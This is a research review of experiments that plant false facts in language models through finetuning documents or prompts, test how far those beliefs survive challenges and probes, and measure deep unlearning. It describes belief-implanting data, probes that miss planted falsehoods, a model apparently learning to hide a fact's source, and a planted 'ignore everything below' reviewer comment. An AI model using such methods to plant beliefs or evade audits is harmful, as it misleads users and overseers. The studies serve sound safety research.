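Slocum and colleagues trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the existing weights, instead of retraining all of Llama's weights. Their usual adapter had rank 64, so it built its adjustment to each weight matrix from 64 simple patterns. A rank-1 adapter, with one pattern per matrix, worked much less well after one pass through the documents, but it also planted the facts reliably after ten.

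A rank-1 adapter can make a model give coordinated wrong answers to many different questions, so a large set of false answers can come from a very small change to the model. This matters for the safety argument of Bengio and colleagues, which relies on harmful plans requiring many independent deviations. But it doesn't show that such a change is likely to arise by accident. Here, 40,000 documents pushed the model towards one falsehood, while Bengio and colleagues assume that training gives no signal favouring the harmful pattern.

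### Falsehoods under challenge

To test whether the models would abandon the planted facts when challenged, the researchers told each one that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained models changed few of their answers, while the prompted models often reverted to the true ones. For example, one prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment, but the document-trained model still answered that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent.

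The document-trained models also retained most planted facts through a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, which was meant to point out contradictions. In the published debate about Kansas, its objections were weak. It repeatedly objected that a margin of 52 to 48 was too narrow to change the law at once, although an amendment that passes narrowly still passes. The invented account also mentioned opposition in the suburbs of Camden County, which does not exist in Kansas, but Claude repeated the name without objecting. A falsehood can survive this kind of debate because the challenger doesn't raise the facts that contradict it.

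In another test, the researchers did look for outside facts that contradicted the planted one and confronted the models with them. The models usually kept the falsehood and argued that both could be true, often adding vaguely that the matter needed "a nuanced understanding". This appeal to nuance works as an auxiliary hypothesis that nobody has spelled out. The second force that rescues a false law of gravity implies a definite orbit for every planet, but the appeal to nuance implies nothing, so it can't keep later answers consistent.

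More time to think did not make the false answers consistently rarer either. The researchers planted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed sides while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

Contradictory search results were much more effective. When the model appeared to have searched the web and found the true account, it often stopped giving the false answer. But search results that supported a falsehood shifted an unmodified model towards it by about as much. The models seem to have followed whatever text was in their context, whether or not it was true.

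The egregious facts were the most fragile. The model trained on the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Those answers contradict each other, so its revision was not coherent. Egregious facts also needed more distinct training documents. For example, one such fact was that programmers commonly mark code with a comment telling reviewers to ignore everything below it. Training repeatedly on 2,000 different documents, instead of once on 40,000, lowered the share of false answers about this practice from 80 to 50 percent. For the more plausible facts, the share fell only slightly.

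Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that somebody had written it to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims, but they believed the others almost as strongly as they did without it. A coherent reader would barely raise its probability for a claim because of such documents, so we should be careful about treating these models as examples of coherent revision.

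### Looking inside the model

When answers can't be checked against each other, an auditor might still find a falsehood by examining a model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues tried this with linear probes, simple classifiers that use this activity to predict whether the model is processing a true or false statement. They trained a probe on 200 statements about unrelated companies, artists, plants and other subjects. For most planted falsehoods that weren't egregious, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false.

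The probe also made this mistake with prompted models, even though those models could still produce the truth when told to scrutinize their beliefs. Prompted models are the most like a predictor that shades its answers, so this result is discouraging for reading a predictor's honest estimate directly from its activity.

A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts they had left alone, and tested each of the 60 with a probe trained on the other 59. The probe detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed every false event dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. The falsehoods it missed were those that conflicted least with what the model had already learned.

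The probe may also have detected some falsehoods for an irrelevant reason, the style of the invented documents. They used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe had partly learned to detect whether a statement seemed normal. It might have missed more of the false facts if the documents had been written differently, and a falsehood that didn't come from documents would lack this stylistic cue.

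### Why each fact needed a whole world

To plant each fact, Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, including background, supporting reasons and some consequences. A single sentence would have left open which other facts change with it, just as the inverse-cube law alone leaves open whether the length of the year changes. The description specifies one of the many revisions that coherence allows.

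One of the subtle facts describes what would happen if the Antarctic ice sheet collapsed. In this invented account, the bedrock would rise by 15 metres a year because the mantle beneath it is unusually hot. It would complete 85 percent of a total rise of 500 to 550 metres within 25 years, and sea level would go up by 38 metres instead of 58. A model that learns this description can answer questions about the mantle, the speed of the rise and the coastlines. But the numbers are slightly inconsistent, because 25 years at 15 metres a year is 375 metres, and 85 percent of even the lower total is 425. Someone who invents a world by hand can easily introduce new contradictions while trying to remove old ones.

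The need for a description also explains some of the trouble with direct editing. The researchers had to break each description into single-sentence edits. An edit such as "the amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent" is too short to identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it to the other edits. If the edit includes more context, it attaches partly to the wrong words. The poor results for direct editing therefore reflect the method more than how strongly facts resist change.

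### Plausibility and connectedness

The main finding is that plausible falsehoods spread and last while egregious ones are brittle. This does not by itself show that central facts are harder to falsify, because the egregious facts are both less plausible and, on the whole, more densely connected than the rest. Unlike the law of gravity, the golfer Dustin Johnson's decision about joining a new league, another of the planted facts, has little evidence behind it and few consequences. If a false law of gravity is brittle in a model, the cause could be the evidence for the true law, the number of other facts that depend on it, or both.

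Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility but not connectedness. Before planting the facts, they recorded how much probability the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted how well each fact would take hold, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, meaning it accounted for about 60 percent of the variation among the 24 facts. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less. Connectedness might explain some of the remaining 40 percent. It might also explain part of the 60 percent, since a model may find a claim improbable because so many other facts count against it.

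How implausible a fact on the list is does not always match how many other answers depend on it. Another egregious fact was that New Zealand has a third main island, between the North Island and the South Island, with 650,000 people. It contradicts every map, yet few questions about the rest of the world depend on it. The survival of the Syrian government would affect a great deal of later politics, and the model readily adopted the false events set after its training data ended. But this hardly tests a densely connected fact, because the model had learned nothing about those later politics and had few answers to revise. The researchers also chose surprising real events, such as the government's fall, so the false versions often seemed more likely than the truth, given what the model had learned.

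### False facts in the prompt

A later experiment removes one of these uncertainties, which is whether models infer the consequences of a falsehood or have read them in training. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build a single model that would treat any fact in a marked field of its prompt as true. They trained Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's small open-weight model, on documents about 1,025 false facts, with about 500 documents for most of them. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact. They then filled the field with false facts that the model had never seen in training.

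One of their test facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. They asked the model how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is, and which North American capital a visitor should choose to be at the highest altitude. No training document had worked out the answers for this fact. An answer counted only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

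On simple questions about new facts, the original model met this standard 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and to 86 percent after training on 10,000. Using more documents per fact helped much less. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 500 raised the rate from 21 to 32 percent.

On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model did nearly as well as models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. This held for egregious and subtle facts and for events before the end of the training data. It did worse on later events, and Sutradhar and Roger suggest that the model attributed these to the prompt because its training data contained nothing about them. Slocum and colleagues had found such events among the easiest to plant with documents, so how easily a falsehood can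 be planted in a model depends on the method as well as the fact.

The model also followed the falsehood less often than the models trained on one fact each when a question took the real world for granted. One such question asked about ferry routes with a good view of New York's skyline, which makes no sense if the city is in the Himalayas. The model also gave up the falsehood more readily when a user insisted that reliable sources said the opposite. Results were again weakest for egregious facts and later events.

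Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. Scores improved on several tests, and the model held its position more often when challenged. But the researchers warn that this trained the model on nearly the same behaviour they were measuring. The model may have learned to hide where the fact came from without treating it any more like knowledge.

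A test for internal signs of disbelief used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of a model into words the model is disposed to produce. In the original model, a false fact in the prompt brought up many words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the trained model, a false fact brought up no more of these words than a true one did. The lens would miss a form of disbelief that the model doesn't connect with those words.

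The experiment also shows that a model can derive many false answers about a Himalayan New York from a single sentence, without having stored any of them. A predictor without memory, like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, might likewise need to store only a false premise and a habit of reasoning from it, rather than a separate false answer for every query. However, Sutradhar and Roger had to train the habit deliberately and supplied the premise in every conversation.

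After training on documents about a single false fact, a comparison model also became worse at telling real places and things from invented ones, such as the made-up mineral orrenite. The model trained on many facts at once mostly kept this ability. None of the planted facts implies anything about orrenite, so the damage came from the training, and counting every changed answer would overstate how many had to change.

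Stronger models might not behave the same way. Sutradhar and Roger used models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and expect that more capable ones might detect more conflicts. But Slocum and colleagues found that planted facts were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones, in families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

### Deleting a fact and whatever implies it

Research on unlearning, the attempt to remove specific information from a model, comes closer to counting forced changes. If a model no longer gives a fact but still gives other facts that imply it, anyone can work it out again. Similarly, a model that denies a fact must change enough of its other answers that they no longer imply it, or the denial won't be coherent.

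*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) makes the problem precise with invented families. Its data cover 100 fictitious people, with 400 family relationships and 300 facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs. A set of 48 rules connects the relationships. For example, if Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross, then Wyatt is Camila's child. To delete this last fact so that it can't be deduced again, at least one premise must also be deleted from every set of facts that implies it, while the rules stay fixed. This is a hitting-set problem. A deleted premise may itself follow from other facts, so the same must be done for each one.

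The researchers tried to delete 55 facts, and for some of them they had to remove more than ten facts. There was rarely only one minimal set of facts to remove, and for over half of the facts they examined, their program found between 6 and 17 such sets.

A predictor can avoid some of these deletions if the rules allow exceptions. The rule about Camila fails for stepchildren, so a predictor could keep both premises and deny the conclusion by adding one more auxiliary hypothesis, that Wyatt has a different mother. Other rules have no such exception. If Wyatt's mother is Camila, then Wyatt is Camila's child, so a predictor can't keep the first statement and deny the second.

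Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Recall measured the share of a minimal set that a model had forgotten, and accuracy measured the share of all the other facts that it still knew. No method reached 0.8 on both. The best result came from gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted answer less likely, on Llama 2 7B, where accuracy averaged 0.77 when recall was at least 0.8. So in deleting one fact, the model also lost roughly 160 of the 700 or so facts outside the minimal set, all of which a perfect method would have kept. Accuracy fell much more on family relationships than on birthplaces and jobs. Deleting just the target, with its premises left in place, lowered accuracy very little.

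### Many paths, few cuts

These 2024 methods had no information about which premises to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) supplies that information. It uses two newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma4-31B-Base, and relationships from the Harry Potter novels. For instance, a model that has unlearned that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that both are children of Arthur Weasley.

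For each model, the researchers chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths, meaning chains of other known facts that together imply the target. Qwen had 3,197 such paths and Gemma 2,794, or about 32 and 28 per target. Many of them came from a search of each model's own knowledge. The researchers then weighted each fact by the model's confidence in it and selected a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every path found between the two people in the target. The cut therefore tends to spare the facts the model is most confident in.

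The researchers compared deleting only the targets, the targets and the cut, and the targets and every supporting fact found. The table shows averages over five training methods. The forgetting score is 1 if every supporting path is broken and 0 if the model's confidence in the paths has not changed. The nearby score is the share of other facts about the same people and their connections for which the model's answer stays the same.

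| Facts deleted | Number (Qwen / Gemma) | Forgetting, Qwen | Nearby, Qwen | Forgetting, Gemma | Nearby, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 / 100 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 236 / 232 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Targets and all support found | 616 / 639 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The cuts are small. On Qwen, deleting 136 extra facts broke all 2,618 supporting paths that the search had found, or about 19 paths per deletion. On Gemma, deleting 132 extra facts broke 1,376 paths. Many paths must therefore run through the same few facts. The average is 1.3 or 1.4 extra deletions per target, but a single target might well need more, because one fact may support several targets and the researchers report only the totals.

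Deleting all the supporting facts produced a higher forgetting score than deleting only the minimum cut, but did far more damage, especially to Gemma. With gradient ascent, Gemma's forgetting score was 1.000, but its scores on nearby facts and a general reasoning test fell to zero. The forgetting score counts any wrong answer about a supporting fact as a broken path, so a model too damaged to answer correctly gets a perfect score. With the minimum cut, Gemma scored 0.905 on nearby facts and 0.698 on reasoning (down from 0.814 before any unlearning), but its forgetting score fell to 0.690.

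Some of the cut's advantage came from more training. When Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's targets-only training set to 236 examples, the average forgetting score rose from 0.76 to 0.84, about halfway to the cut's 0.92. Training on the larger set also harmed nearby facts less than the cut did.

Deleting only the targets broke or weakened most of the paths in Qwen, although it should have left the supporting facts alone. This was probably partly because some targets support one another, but the type of training also mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained low-rank adapters on the same 100 targets instead of adjusting all the weights, the forgetting scores ranged from −0.64 to 0.11, depending on the training method. A negative score means the model had on balance become more confident in the paths. The facts and their logical connections were the same in both cases, so how far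 the change spread depended largely on how the researchers trained the model.

### Separating connections from plausibility

None of these four studies varies a fact's number of connections while holding its plausibility fixed. Wang and colleagues come close by comparing the 50, 100 and 200 best-supported facts. The average forgetting score on Qwen is 0.99 for the top 50, 0.92 for the top 100 and 0.73 for the top 200. But the larger groups also have more facts to delete at once, and the search may have missed more of the paths supporting the added facts.

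The invented families would suit such an experiment better. Their members are fictitious, and the models learned every relationship in the same training, so no relationship should start out much more plausible than another, apart from hints such as shared surnames. The number of facts that must be removed still varies widely between targets. Wu and colleagues average over all 55 targets, but somebody could compare targets with small and large minimal sets, or train the models to assert a false relationship instead of forgetting a true one. If evidence makes a fact hard to falsify, resistance should grow with the number of separate derivations of the target, and much less, or not at all, with the number of facts that follow from it.
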